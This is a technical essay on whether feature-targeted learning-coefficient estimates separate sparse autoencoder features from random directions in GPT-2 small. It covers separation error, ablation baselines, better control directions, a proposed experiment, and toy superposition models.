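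Each set of 500 estimates took about 25 minutes on eight consumer graphics cards, or 24 seconds of one card's time per direction. A dictionary of 25,000 entries would take about 21 hours on the same cards, and larger models would take longer.

### How well the two groups separated

SAE features had higher estimates on average for both variants:

| Variant | SAE features, mean (standard deviation) | Random directions, mean (standard deviation) | δ |
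|---|---|---|---|
| Functional LLC | 60.67 (15.24) | 21.90 (2.51) | 0.4% |
| Behavioral LLC | 52.74 (2.66) | 47.80 (1.26) | 8.5% |

The separation error δ measures how much the groups overlap. Choose a threshold x, label every direction above it a feature, and label the rest random. Let P(x) be the share of SAE features that score at most x, and Q(x) the share of random directions that do. With equal groups, the error rate is the average of P(x) and 1 − Q(x), which is lowest where Q(x) exceeds P(x) by the most. Banuel Dabbah and Boag therefore define

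δ = ½ · [1 − max |P(x) − Q(x)|].

δ ranges from 0, when the two groups' scores don't overlap, to 50%, when their scores are identical and classification is no better than chance. For the functional LLC, the largest gap between P and Q is 0.992, so δ is 0.4% and the best threshold misclassifies 4 of the 1,000 directions. For the behavioral LLC, the gap is 0.83 and the best threshold misclassifies 85.

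The functional result is a little better than the means and standard deviations suggest. Two bell curves with those values would give about 11 errors, around nine of them features with low scores. Banuel Dabbah and Boag mention some outliers. A few features with very high scores could explain the difference, since they would raise the standard deviation without causing errors.

For the behavioral LLC, bell curves predict about 95 errors, close to the actual 85. With these curves, the best threshold is near 49.9, with about 14% of the features below it and 5% of the random directions above it. These error rates make the behavioral LLC a poor tool for screening a dictionary. If 5% of a dictionary's directions were spurious and scored like random ones, the test would flag about 18% of the dictionary, and almost three quarters of the flagged directions would be real features. The δ of 8.5% sounds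 better because it is calculated for a set in which half of the directions are random.

The functional LLC separated features from random directions better than the behavioral LLC did. But only the functional LLC had a threshold, so either the threshold or the choice of loss could explain the difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that features stand out more in how the network computes them than in how they affect the output. Running the functional LLC without a threshold, or the behavioral LLC with one, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

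The threshold may also explain why, for random directions, the behavioral estimate in the table is more than twice the functional one. This would be impossible for the exact coefficients if both variants used the same values. Each variant also had its own sampler settings, so we should compare the groups within a row and not the rows with each other.

None of these numbers is likely to be close to a true coefficient. If a random direction's values follow a bell curve around zero, about 42,000 of the 262,000 tokens exceed the threshold. If small changes to the weights can move most of those values independently, the exact functional coefficient on this dataset is around 20,000, but the average estimate was 22. The sampler was probably responding only to the steepest directions in weight space. The two groups clearly differ in something the sampler measures, but that difference may not correspond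 to a difference in λ.

### What ablation and sparsity found

A simpler method might separate the groups just as well, so Banuel Dabbah and Boag tried several ablations on the same directions. They replaced each direction's activation with either zero or its dataset mean, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. They also measured how concentrated this effect was, using a sparsity score that compares the sum of the effects with the square root of the sum of their squares. They averaged both measures over the whole dataset and, separately, over only the k data points where the direction activated most strongly.

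Using only the strongest activations worked much better, as expected. A dictionary feature is inactive on most inputs, so averaging over all of them would mostly measure what happens when the feature is absent. Replacing values with their mean separated features from random directions much better than replacing them with zero when measured by KL divergence, but slightly worse when measured by sparsity. This may be because many directions have a mean far from zero. Setting such a direction to zero changes every activation by a large amount, whether or not the direction is a feature.

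The best version of each ablation measure compares with the LLCs as follows:

| Measure | δ | Misclassified out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional LLC | 0.4% | 4 |
| KL divergence, mean-ablation, top 16 data points | 1% | 10 |
| Sparsity of the effect, zero-ablation, top 8 data points | 4.6% | 46 |
| Behavioral LLC | 8.5% | 85 |

Both ablation measures separated the groups better than the behavioral LLC did, and they need no sampling.

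The δ for ablation may depend on how sparse the SAE is, and perhaps the δ for the LLC does too. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim changed activations along SAE directions and found that the effect on the model's predictions varied with the SAE's sparsity.

Banuel Dabbah and Boag also checked whether the functional LLC only reflected how often a direction is active. They compared how often the two groups' values fell below the one-standard-deviation threshold. Because the functional LLC treats a whole sequence as one input, they also compared the groups after combining the values at all token positions into a single size per sequence. They conclude that the statistics of a feature's activity don't fully explain the result, but they give no δ for either check in the text.

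These checks make it unlikely that sparsity explains the whole difference, but it could still contribute. In the lookup example, where each token has its own weights, a feature that fires on fewer tokens has a lower coefficient. Sparsity alone would therefore give features lower coefficients than random directions, the opposite of the result in GPT-2. But tokens in a language model share most of their weights, so the lookup example doesn't show which way sparsity affects the GPT-2 estimates.

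### Four errors against ten

The functional LLC made 4 errors in 1,000 and the best ablation measure made 10, but these numbers are too small to establish that the functional LLC is better. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 0.1% to 1.0% for the functional LLC and about 0.5% to 1.8% for the ablation measure. Banuel Dabbah and Boag describe the two as comparable and say that four errors are too few for a good estimate.

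Since both measures scored the same directions, we can also compare them on just the directions that one classified correctly and the other didn't. The number of such directions depends on how many errors the two measures have in common, which the post doesn't report. If they have none in common, there are 14 such directions, split 10 to 4 in the LLC's favor. Two equally good measures would split these at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. If ablation also misclassified all four of the directions that the LLC got wrong, the split would be 6 to 0. That would be stronger evidence, since two equally good measures would produce so uneven a split only about 3% of the time.

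For ablation, the researchers reported the combinations of settings that separated the groups best, which makes the 1% a little optimistic. They didn't optimize the functional LLC's one-standard-deviation threshold this way, so that measure may have more room to improve. For both measures, they chose the dividing line using the same directions on which they counted the errors, so the error rates on new directions would probably be somewhat higher.

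A larger experiment could settle the question. If the true error rates are 0.4% and 1%, a test with about 3,000 directions would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its LLC estimates would take only two and a half hours on the same eight cards.

For now, there is little reason to prefer the LLC to ablation just for separating SAE features from random directions, because ablation is about as accurate and takes less computation. The LLC would be worth the extra computation if it gave different information. It might, because the functional LLC depends on how earlier layers compute a direction, while ablation depends on how later layers use it.

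### Why the two measures are correlated

Banuel Dabbah and Boag found that the functional LLC had a correlation with the best ablation measure of 0.47 among the SAE features and 0.38 among the random directions. At 0.47, either measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other, so the two are not interchangeable.

They suggest two explanations for the correlation among SAE features, which could both be true:

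- **Imperfect features.** SAE directions only approximate the network's true features. The better approximations might have both a higher LLC and a larger ablation effect.
- **Important features.** The features that matter most for the output may be the ones for which it is efficient to use more of weight space. Training may therefore constrain the weights more tightly, giving a higher LLC, for features that the network relies on heavily.

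Training a second SAE would be one way to test the first explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* matched the features of SAEs trained from different random starting points. Some features had a close counterpart in the other SAE, while others, which the paper calls orphans, were matched with a largely unrelated feature. If the first explanation is right and orphans tend to be poor approximations, they should score lower on both measures. If the correlation remained just as strong among the features with close counterparts, the second explanation would be more plausible.

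The correlation among random directions is harder to explain, since none of them should be a feature. Banuel Dabbah and Boag found that the correlation came mostly from directions whose scores approached those of SAE features, and that it almost disappeared among directions with below-median scores. They suggest that these high-scoring directions happen to lie close to features, perhaps ones outside their sample of 500.

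Discarding the upper half of the data weakens almost any correlation. For two normally distributed measures, a correlation of 0.38 falls to about 0.18 if we keep only the directions below the median on both. Some of the drop is therefore due to discarding data rather than to anything special about the high-scoring directions.

Second, a random direction in 768 dimensions is rarely close to any dictionary feature. In a dictionary of 25,000 features, the closest one to a typical random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. Across 500 random directions, the best match would be around 0.2, which accounts for 4% of the direction's squared length. The random directions therefore wouldn't be near-copies of features, though a feature with very large activations could still noticeably affect the values.

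Both measures may rise together in both groups simply because some directions have larger values than others. Changing the weights will tend to change larger values more, and so will ablating them, whether or not the direction is a feature.

A commenter asked whether the correlation might be related to error correction, the idea that later layers suppress disturbances unless they lie along a feature. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tested this by pushing activations towards single directions and towards mixtures of two. The models were more sensitive to single SAE directions than to the mixtures. This is further reason to think that later layers treat SAE directions differently, but it doesn't show how the earlier weights compute them.

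### Reading the score of a single feature

The average functional LLC of an SAE feature was about 15 of the random group's standard deviations above the random average. We can therefore be fairly confident that a direction scoring 60 isn't a random vector drawn in the same way. But we already know that a dictionary feature came from an SAE, so we usually want to know instead whether the network learned it or it is an artifact of the SAE.

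At most four of the 500 SAE features scored like random directions, and this near-perfect separation is hard to interpret. If the functional LLC reliably gave spurious directions low scores, over 99% of these features would have to be learned. The alternative is that spurious directions from an SAE also get high scores, perhaps because they follow the overall shape of the activations in a way that random vectors don't. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Banuel Dabbah and Boag had no independent labels for the 500 features and treated them all as approximately correct.

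Other work makes it risky to assume that nearly all of these 500 features are learned. Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can reconstruct artificial data well while finding almost none of the true directions, and the orphan features show that a dictionary depends partly on its random starting point. But an orphan could still be a real feature that the other SAE missed, so we can't tell from either result how many of the 500 are spurious.

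We also don't know how to interpret differences among the features. The standard deviation of their estimates was 15.24, about six times that of the random directions, but a feature that scores 90 may just be more complex or have larger values than one that scores 45, without being more genuine. Some of the spread could also come from the sampler, and the post doesn't report how much one direction's estimate changes between runs. The spread can't be pure noise, because the estimates have a correlation of 0.47 with the ablation effect, which is possible only if at least 22% of their variance is repeatable.

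Banuel Dabbah and Boag were aware of these gaps. Their open questions include whether SAE features with random-like scores are real features, whether those with high scores are, and whether one can find random directions that score like features. Answering the first two would require features whose status we already know, for instance from a small network with a known circuit.

### The follow-ups

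In the post, Banuel Dabbah and Boag planned larger experiments and tests on other models, SAEs and variants of the LLC. They also wanted to study the outliers and the SAE features with random-like scores, and to develop a theory of why the groups differ. They expected to say more about the correlation with ablation in later posts. In his reply to Lucius, Banuel Dabbah said they were already checking earlier layers, and that they would compare their estimates with a count of the Hessian's zero eigenvalues and share the results.

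None of this seems to have appeared. The authors' forum pages list only *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, from July 2024. They may have published elsewhere or found results that they didn't write up, so the absence of further posts isn't evidence that the effect failed to replicate. But the finding still rests on a single exploratory experiment.

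Theoretical work hasn't removed the need for the Hessian comparison either. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, a post from August 2024, combines the known lower bound on λ, half the Hessian's rank, with a proposed upper bound. The upper bound adds at most 1/4 for each remaining dimension of weight space, which is what a loss of w⁴ contributes. For a large model, the two bounds are far apart. GPT-2 small has roughly 100 million weights before layer 9, so a Hessian of rank 20,000 would only place λ between 10,000 and about 25 million.

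Comparing the LLC with the Hessian's trace might be more informative than counting zero eigenvalues. For the functional loss without a threshold or a logarithm, the trace is twice the average squared length of the gradient of a direction's value with respect to the weights. One can estimate it from a sample of gradients without running any chains. Ji and colleagues found that a similar measure of curvature ranked the components of Pythia-1B almost exactly as the LLC did. If the trace also separated SAE features from random directions with only a few errors, the LLC's sensitivity to higher-order flatness would probably have contributed little to the GPT-2 result.

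## Choosing comparison directions and ruling out other explanations

In GPT-2 small, the best threshold on the functional LLC misclassified only 4 of 1,000 directions. But half of those directions were random vectors, which differ from SAE features in several ways that don't involve learning. Any of these differences could have produced the gap in LLC between the two groups.

### Why random directions are a weak baseline

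A random unit vector is equally likely to point in any direction in activation space, but activations vary far more along some directions than others. For this reason, one commenter on *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions* expected random directions to be a weak baseline. The activations' variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu, where Σ is their covariance matrix.

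If a layer has 768 dimensions and a total variance of 768, half of it along a single dominant direction, the other 767 directions have a variance of about 0.5 each. A vector whose cosine similarity to the dominant direction is c then has a variance of about 0.5 + 383.5c². For random vectors this averages 1, and 95% of them fall below 2.5. A feature with c = 0.3 has a variance of 35, so we could tell it from virtually every random vector without examining the weights.

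The LLC might do the same thing indirectly, since an estimate can rise with the scale of a direction's values even when λ stays the same. In GPT-2 small, the average functional estimate was 2.8 times as high for features as for random directions. If estimates rose in proportion to variance, a 2.8-fold difference in variance would be enough to produce that gap.

Research on steering vectors shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested one meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. It had an effect of 4.23 on their behavior score. They compared it with three groups of 320 control directions, scaling every vector so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

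| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random within the eight directions of greatest variance | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Rebuilt with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 |

The steering vector is an average of differences between paired examples, and the controls in the last group are averages of the same differences with the sign of each flipped at random. The vector looks exceptional compared with uniformly random directions, but many of the other controls come close to it.

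But a control can also be too similar to the direction under test. A quarter of the sign-flipped controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and all four that beat it had cosines above 0.8, so they were partly copies of it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing these cosines alongside the result, which would be just as useful for LLC measurements.

### Better comparison directions

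A commenter called Hoagy asked whether the average of several SAE features looks different from a single feature. Features might lie in an unusual region of activation space without any particular direction in it being meaningful. Averages scoring clearly lower than single features would rule out that explanation, but scores as high or higher would be ambiguous. The average of four perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so it may be constrained by all four circuits, as Lucius argued for random directions. Averaging also amplifies anything the features have in common, but giving each feature a random sign can prevent this.

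The commenter who called the baseline weak also suggested using directions that point from one recorded activation towards another. These directions vary in the same ways as the activations, so they would test whether features score highly just because they point where activations vary most. However, activations can vary much more along these directions than along the feature. In the 768-dimensional example, if activations follow a bell curve, their variance averages about 130 along these directions, compared with 35 along the feature.

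A similar option is to draw random vectors from a Gaussian with covariance Σ. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoders of their random SAEs this way. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised one design's explained variance from 43% to 57%, closing a third of the gap to the fully trained SAE, but the causal editing score hardly changed (0.56 and 0.55). Covariance can therefore matter much more for one measure than for another, and the GPT-2 experiment doesn't show how much it matters for the LLC.

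One can also compare a feature with others from its own dictionary. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses this control for edits meant to stop a model from revealing personal information. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the region where activations lie, so adding it may disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. The paper therefore replaces each selected feature with 20 other active features from the same SAE, at the same positions and strength. For the LLC, this control would show whether one feature differs from the others in its dictionary, but not whether the dictionary as a whole is learned.

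### Controls for the other differences

To control for scale, it is safer to compare directions that already have similar variance than to divide each direction's values by their standard deviation, which can overcorrect. Suppose the activation is W·*x* and every entry of the matrix W can vary. A small change to W then changes the value along any unit vector by the same amount on average, however much that value varies across inputs. Dividing by a small standard deviation would make low-variance directions look more constrained than they are. With two matrices, W₂·W₁·*x*, changes to W₁ have larger effects along directions that W₂ amplifies, and these often have high variance too. Variance and sensitivity to the weights are therefore related but not proportional.

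For the behavioral LLC, the directions should also have similar effects on the output when we push activations along them by a fixed amount. This kind of matching can greatly change a result. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) describes a model of brain recordings in which removing alpha waves changed SAE activity 7.33 times as much as a sham filter did. The ratio was 1.42 when both filters distorted the signal equally.

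**Firing frequency.** For both features and random directions, we can count the tokens that exceed the LLC's threshold. To match on such a count, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) ranks an SAE's features by firing frequency, then pairs each feature in one group with the closest unused feature in the other. Discarding pairs more than 10 percentile points apart reduced the difference between the groups from 0.72 to 0.08 standard deviations, but removed about 30% of the features being matched.

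Matching only the average number of active features per token is not enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a random dictionary and an SAE had almost the same mean, between 122 and 128. But the random dictionary's median was only 50, and 11% of its features never fired on the sample, because a single threshold was applied to directions with very different variances. For the LLC, each direction's threshold could instead be set so that the same share of tokens exceeds it. At 0.5%, every direction in the GPT-2 experiment would have been active on about 1,300 tokens.

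**Closeness to token embeddings.** The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward, so a direction near an embedding can respond to that token without any head or MLP computing it. We can match directions on their highest cosine similarity with any token embedding, and on the entropy measure that Heap and colleagues used, which is high when a feature's activity is spread over many tokens. Estimating the LLC of some embedding directions would also help. These directions are learned, because training shaped them, but they require only a lookup. If SAE features had higher LLCs than these directions, the LLC would be responding to more than the lookup.

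Banuel Dabbah and Boag chose among 32 sampler settings by eye, but luck alone can't explain their reported separation error δ of 0.4%. For two groups of 500 with identical distributions, δ would be about 47%, and choosing the best of 32 independent attempts would lower it only to about 45%. The greater danger is that estimates can look stable at settings where they mostly measure scale.

The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of directions and test them on another. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *HiPACE*, a study of how SAEs represent families of words such as fruits. They chose a statistic for each of two layers using 50 families, fixed the whole analysis, and then applied it to new families. The correlations weakened slightly, from −0.68 to −0.61 in one layer and from −0.93 to −0.91 in the other. They also compared the real families with 500 sets of randomly regrouped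 words, none of which gave as strong a result. But they acknowledge that these controls didn't jointly match word frequency, decoder norm and similarity in spelling or meaning.

The GPT-2 experiment risks circularity because it used SAE features as a stand-in for learned ones. The more of those features are spurious, the weaker the evidence from the experiment.

### How many dictionary features are spurious?

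Heap and colleagues made their untrained networks by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without keeping the trained embeddings. They also tested the weights from before training. In another control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and interpretability scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that SAEs find interpretable features in untrained networks because random weights preserve information about which token is present.

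Trained models mostly have different features from randomized ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports very low similarity between SAEs for trained and randomized versions of language models, measured on 40,000 tokens. But this similarity is between whole dictionaries, so we can't use it to identify which individual features are spurious.

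The headline results for frozen SAEs also need careful reading, because training an SAE usually helps. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with frozen versions in 30 cases, using three training runs per setting. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, was significantly better at identifying concepts with a single entry in 21, and was significantly better at causal editing in 20. The benefit on the last two tests was often small.

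Their results on artificial data are more worrying. When some true directions were much more frequent than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Each dictionary had as many entries as there were true directions, so unless many entries were duplicates, most entries in the three weaker designs matched no true direction.

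Another approach is to retrain an SAE from different random starting points and see which features recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features recurred either almost always or almost never.

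Gerasimov and colleagues called features stable if they recurred at least 95% of the time and unstable if they recurred at most 5% of the time. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features still mattered far less for both the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions.

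Together, the unstable features occupied a region of activation space that was similar from one SAE to another, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs often divide up the same region in different ways. An individual unstable direction may be arbitrary even though the network uses the region. Such a direction could easily get a higher LLC than a uniformly random vector, which would explain why almost no SAE feature in the GPT-2 experiment scored like a random one. The region is large, though, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's, or some 450 to 500 dimensions if the layer has 768.

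The share of stable features also depends on how the SAE is trained. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on the small language model Pythia-70m. The share of features that recurred in both other SAEs was 64% with 64 active entries per token, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. The last figure is so low partly because most entries in those dictionaries rarely or never fired. The matches weren't accidental, since no feature had a match when Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, and matched features in the real dictionaries fired on largely the same tokens.

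Evidence also suggests that many features don't depend on the details of training. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, studied SAEs of many sizes for two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the match rate was mostly 0% and never above 15%. The two models don't generate text, so the percentages may not apply to a layer of GPT-2.

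Recurrence shows that the activations determine a feature, but it doesn't prove that the network learned it. An SAE trained on an untrained network's activations might also return the same single-token features every time.

A feature also doesn't have to be a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. The SAEs covered it with many entries, each active on a short arc. In a simulation based on the same idea, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million distinct features. A network may well have learned such a circle, but no single entry is more real than the directions just beside it. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs divide up features this way in practice, and theirs stopped doing so when the points also varied in distance from the center.

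For these reasons, we can't give a single number for the share of features that are spurious. We also can't confidently label a GPT-2 feature as spurious, so a good test needs several comparison groups, each imperfect, and at least one network in which we know which features are learned and which are spurious.

### A concrete test

The following test combines these controls, using one layer of GPT-2 small and 400 directions per group. The reference group is stable SAE features, and each other group tests a different explanation for those features' high scores.

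| Comparison group | What it would mean if the group scored as high as stable SAE features |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random directions | The original result doesn't replicate |
| Random directions with the activations' covariance | The LLC responds to how activations vary |
| Directions from one recorded activation to another | As above, without assuming a bell curve |
| Averages of four SAE features with random signs | The region matters more than the direction, or averages inherit several circuits' constraints |
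| Token embeddings | A lookup is enough for a high score |
| Unstable SAE features | The LLC can't detect directions that depend on the SAE's starting point |
| SAE features from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights | The LLC doesn't require learning |

The last group also needs its own random directions from the same copy, because activations there may have a different scale.

1. **Label the features.** Train one SAE to supply the features and 20 more from different starting points. Call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 19 of the 20 and unstable if it recurs in none. A feature that recurs 15% of the time still has about a 4% chance of never appearing, so a few labels will be wrong.
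2. **Fix the settings.** Choose the sampler's settings on a separate set of directions, without knowing which group each belongs to. Vary nβ and γ as well as the step size. Then write down the settings, the threshold, the main outcome and a rule for failed runs before estimating anything else. Repeat the final analysis at two other reasonable settings and report all three.
3. **Match the directions.** Pair each stable feature with a direction from the comparison group that has a similar standard deviation, number of active tokens, token entropy and highest cosine with a token embedding. Report how many features have no match. Uniformly random directions may have too little variance to match many features, and the covariance-based group is then the more important comparison.
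4. **Repeat the chains.** Estimate every direction three times with different random numbers, and compare the variation between repeats with the variation between directions. At the speed of the original experiment, 9,600 estimates would take about eight hours on eight graphics cards.
5. **Compare the groups.** Calculate δ on the matched pairs, and do the same for ablation and the Hessian trace. Then swap the labels within pairs at random 1,000 times to see how often chance gives an equally low δ.

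The number of swaps matters because there are seven comparisons. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 7/1,001, or about 0.007. Luo and colleagues used only 100 controls per group in a preliminary experiment, so no result could have met their threshold of 0.01.

The next step is to test the same settings on two small networks with known answers. One consists of separate linear networks, each computing one direction from its own inputs. Without a threshold, the functional LLC is λ = 10 for a direction with 20 inputs and λ = 2.5 for one with 5. Half the directions of each kind should have values ten times as large as the rest. This difference in scale should hardly affect the estimates.

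The other network tests the most important distinction, between learned features and spurious directions. Its input is 40 random bits, each equal to 1 a tenth of the time. Each of 200 pairs of bits has its own random direction in a 50-dimensional layer, and the network is trained to make the layer's activation the sum of the directions whose two bits are both 1. This gives it 200 known features, about two of which are active at a time. An entry of an SAE trained on this layer counts as real if its cosine with any of the 200 directions is at least 0.8, and as spurious if its cosine with every one of them is at most 0.5. The test matches the two groups as before and compares their functional LLCs.

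If the LLC can't separate real from spurious entries in this network, it doesn't do what its proponents hope, even if it separates SAE features from random vectors well in GPT-2. If it succeeds in this network, it could still fail on GPT-2 in two ways. The gap in LLC between features and comparison directions might disappear once the comparison directions have the same variance and firing frequency as the features, or it might be just as large in the copy with random weights.

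## Other singular learning measures compared with learned structure

It is easier to judge whether the LLC can detect learned features in a network whose features we already know. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network small enough that they could calculate some of its coefficients exactly. They worked with the LLC of the whole network, so their results bear only indirectly on single directions. More recent work on susceptibilities, which measure how a network's components respond to changes in the data, also bears only indirectly on single directions.

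### Six features in two dimensions

The toy model takes six numbers, compresses them into two, and tries to rebuild the original six. Each number is a feature. In every input, only one of the six is nonzero, with a value between 0 and 1. The output is

ReLU(WᵀW*x* + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases. The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the two-dimensional hidden layer. Six directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so each feature also affects the outputs for its neighbors. Negative biases help, because the ReLU turns small positive interference into zero once the bias has pushed it below zero.

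Many of the solutions are regular polygons. In a 6-gon, the six columns have equal length and point to the corners of a hexagon. In a 5-gon, five columns form a pentagon, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth feature. Chen and colleagues also describe a 5⁺-gon, in which the sixth bias is 1/12, the sixth feature's average value, so the network outputs that average for the feature on every input.

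| Solution | Features represented | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 5 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 5, with a constant guess for the sixth | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

For these solutions, λ is half the number of constrained directions in weight space. The network has 18 weights, including biases. Rotating all the columns together doesn't change the output, so the 6-gon has 17 constrained directions and λ = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth column and its bias can also vary a little without effect, which leaves 14 constrained directions and λ = 7. The 5⁺-gon doesn't have this freedom, because changing the sixth bias makes the guess worse and a nonzero sixth column makes the guess depend on the other features.

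The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon therefore have the same coefficient λ, although one represents five features and the other six. Their losses differ. Neither λ nor the loss can be used to tell which feature a 5-gon is missing, because there are six kinds of 5-gon, one for each feature the network could ignore, and they all have the same λ and the same loss.

This ambiguity also arises in training. Chen and colleagues started networks near a 4-gon and saw some become 5-gons and then 5⁺-gons. At each step the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. The change from a 5-gon to a 5⁺-gon raises the true λ by 3/2, the same amount as a change from a 5-gon to a 6-gon would, but the network gains only a constant guess. They never saw a 5-gon become a 6-gon.

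The theory's free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from 5-gons to 6-gons at about 600 data points. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. Their SGLD estimates were less accurate than this prediction. For the most degenerate solutions, the estimates were negative without further tuning of the sampler, though their order was correct.

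### Aiming the coefficient at the toy features

Chen and colleagues didn't restrict the LLC to single features, but the model is small enough that we can work out by hand what would happen if they had.

We can compute a weight-refined LLC for each feature by varying only the three weights in its column and bias and freezing the rest. In a 5-gon, this LLC is 3/2 for each represented feature and 0 for the missing one, as we would hope. In a 5⁺-gon, it is 3/2 for all six, so it can't distinguish a feature the network represents from one it estimates without representing.

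The functional LLC of a direction u in the hidden layer is worse at telling features from spurious directions. The value along u is the sum of *x*ᵢ·(u·Wᵢ) over the six features. As in a deep linear network, λ is half the number of inputs, so it is 3 for every direction in the plane, whether the direction points at a feature or between two.

Banuel Dabbah and Boag's threshold changes this. If we count only values more than one standard deviation above zero, a feature constrains the weights only if its largest value along u exceeds that threshold. On a large finite sample of inputs, the coefficients are:

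| Solution | Along a represented feature | Along most other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon, no threshold | 3 | 3 |
| 5-gon, with threshold | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6-gon, no threshold | 3 | 3 |
| 6-gon, with threshold | 3/2 | 1 |

In the 5-gon, the threshold is 0.44. Along a feature's direction, that feature reaches 1.17 and its two neighbors reach 0.36, so one feature counts. Halfway between two features, both reach 0.95, so two count. In the 6-gon, the threshold is 0.54. Along a feature's direction, the two neighbors are close enough to reach 0.66, so three features count. Halfway between two features, two count.

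Features therefore score lower than most other directions in the 5-gon but higher in the 6-gon. The network has learned its features in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from the angles between them. A two-dimensional layer is a poor model of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where neighboring features can be almost perpendicular. But the toy model confirms that a high functional LLC doesn't reliably identify learned features, even without errors from the sampler.

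### Susceptibilities

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, start from the data instead of from directions. A susceptibility describes how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one token y in one context x. For a component C,

χ = −Cov[φ(*w*), ℓ(*w*) − L(*w*)].

φ(*w*) is the rise in average loss when only C's weights move away from their trained values, ℓ(*w*) is the loss on predicting y after x, L(*w*) is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance under the local posterior. The average of φ is closely related to the component's weight-refined LLC, and χ is proportional to how fast that average changes as we give the token more weight in the data. If a token's loss tends to rise more than the average loss when φ is high, the token's susceptibility is negative.

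The draws come from the same kind of sampler used to estimate an LLC. One records φ and the loss on each token of interest at each draw, then computes the covariances across draws. For a given component, the same draws work for any number of tokens, whereas a feature-targeted LLC needs new chains for every direction.

Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities in Pythia-14M for 780,000 tokens in context, taking 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. Each token has a list of 32 susceptibilities, one for each of 32 components. They linked every token to the 45 others with the most similar lists, then searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group, and found 510 clusters.

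The clusters often reflect what a token does in its context. An asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics fall into different clusters. One cluster contains several letters used as variable names after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The researchers checked 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most of them a single description fitted over 90% of the tokens.

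Gordon and colleagues explain this by breaking the distribution of next tokens into patterns, which they call modes. After a full stop, for example, the text may continue with a capitalized word or a new line. One mode describes the average of these continuations, and another the contrast between them. A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the network's responses to the modes, minus a constant, and the weights depend only on the data. If the network hasn't learned a distinction, it should respond very little to the corresponding mode, and that mode can't separate tokens into clusters.

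This gives susceptibilities a direct theoretical connection to learning. Gordon and colleagues also cite some evidence for it from an earlier study of a model with 3 million weights, in which the average susceptibilities for particular patterns were small at the start of training and then grew quickly.

However, the sampler may limit how much these numbers depend on the shape of the loss. Gordon and colleagues used nβ = 3 and γ = 300, so by the quadratic formula the penalty outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below 100. To check whether the loss affected where the samples went, they repeated the analysis with nβ = 0, which replaces the local posterior with Gaussian noise around the trained weights.

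| | Local posterior | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

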